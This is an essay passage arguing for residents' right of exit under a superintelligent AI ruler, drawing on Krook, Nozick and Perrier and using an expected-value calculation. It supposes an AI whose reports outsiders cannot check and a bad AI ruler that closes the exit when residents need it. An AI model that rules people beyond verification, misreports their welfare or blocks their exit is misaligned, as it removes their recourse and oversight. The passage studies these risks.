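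Outward contentment doesn't prove much either. Krook recalls that visitors to the American South took the singing of slaves as a sign of happiness. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. A superintelligence could probably read people's feelings better than those visitors did, but anyone outside the system trying to check its report would be in nearly as bad a position as the visitors were.

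Exit also helps people discover whether a ruler is good. Nozick contrasts designing a society from a blueprint with a "filter", in which people try many arrangements and abandon the ones that fail. He prefers the filter because nobody knows enough to write the blueprint. A superintelligence might know enough, which weakens his argument, but residents could not tell a good blueprint from a bad one by reading it. This difficulty is built into Perrier's definition of a superintelligent economy, which requires some AI's abilities to exceed, by a set margin, what the governing institutions can verify and respond to. If some residents could live under other arrangements and report back, the rest would have evidence that didn't come from the AI.

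Some people would want the right to leave even if they knew the ruler was good. Krook thinks nothing can make up for lost autonomy. Perrier allows for this view by defining a "non-fungible" right as one that no amount of goods could replace for the person who holds it. If a resident sees leaving as such a right, a better medical plan won't compensate her for losing it. The definition doesn't show that people see leaving this way, and many readily give up control for convenience. A ruler that respected its residents would let those who cared about exit keep it, even if most of the others would have traded it away.

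For everyone else, exit is a form of insurance, and its value depends on the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI's rule turns out badly for a resident and she loses 1,000 units of wellbeing, and that leaving would save her 800 of them. The option to leave is then worth 8 units to her on average. Suppose the option also reduces her wellbeing by 2 units on average, because she might leave a good arrangement by mistake. She should keep it unless the chance of bad rule is below 0.25%, and she cannot show that the chance is that low for a system she cannot check.

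That calculation assumes she could still leave if the AI turned out to be bad. If a bad AI would close the exit nine times out of ten, the exit is worth only 0.8 units to her, less than the 2 it costs. The case against exit is therefore strongest when the ruler controls the way out, because the exit is then likely to be closed just when she needs it.
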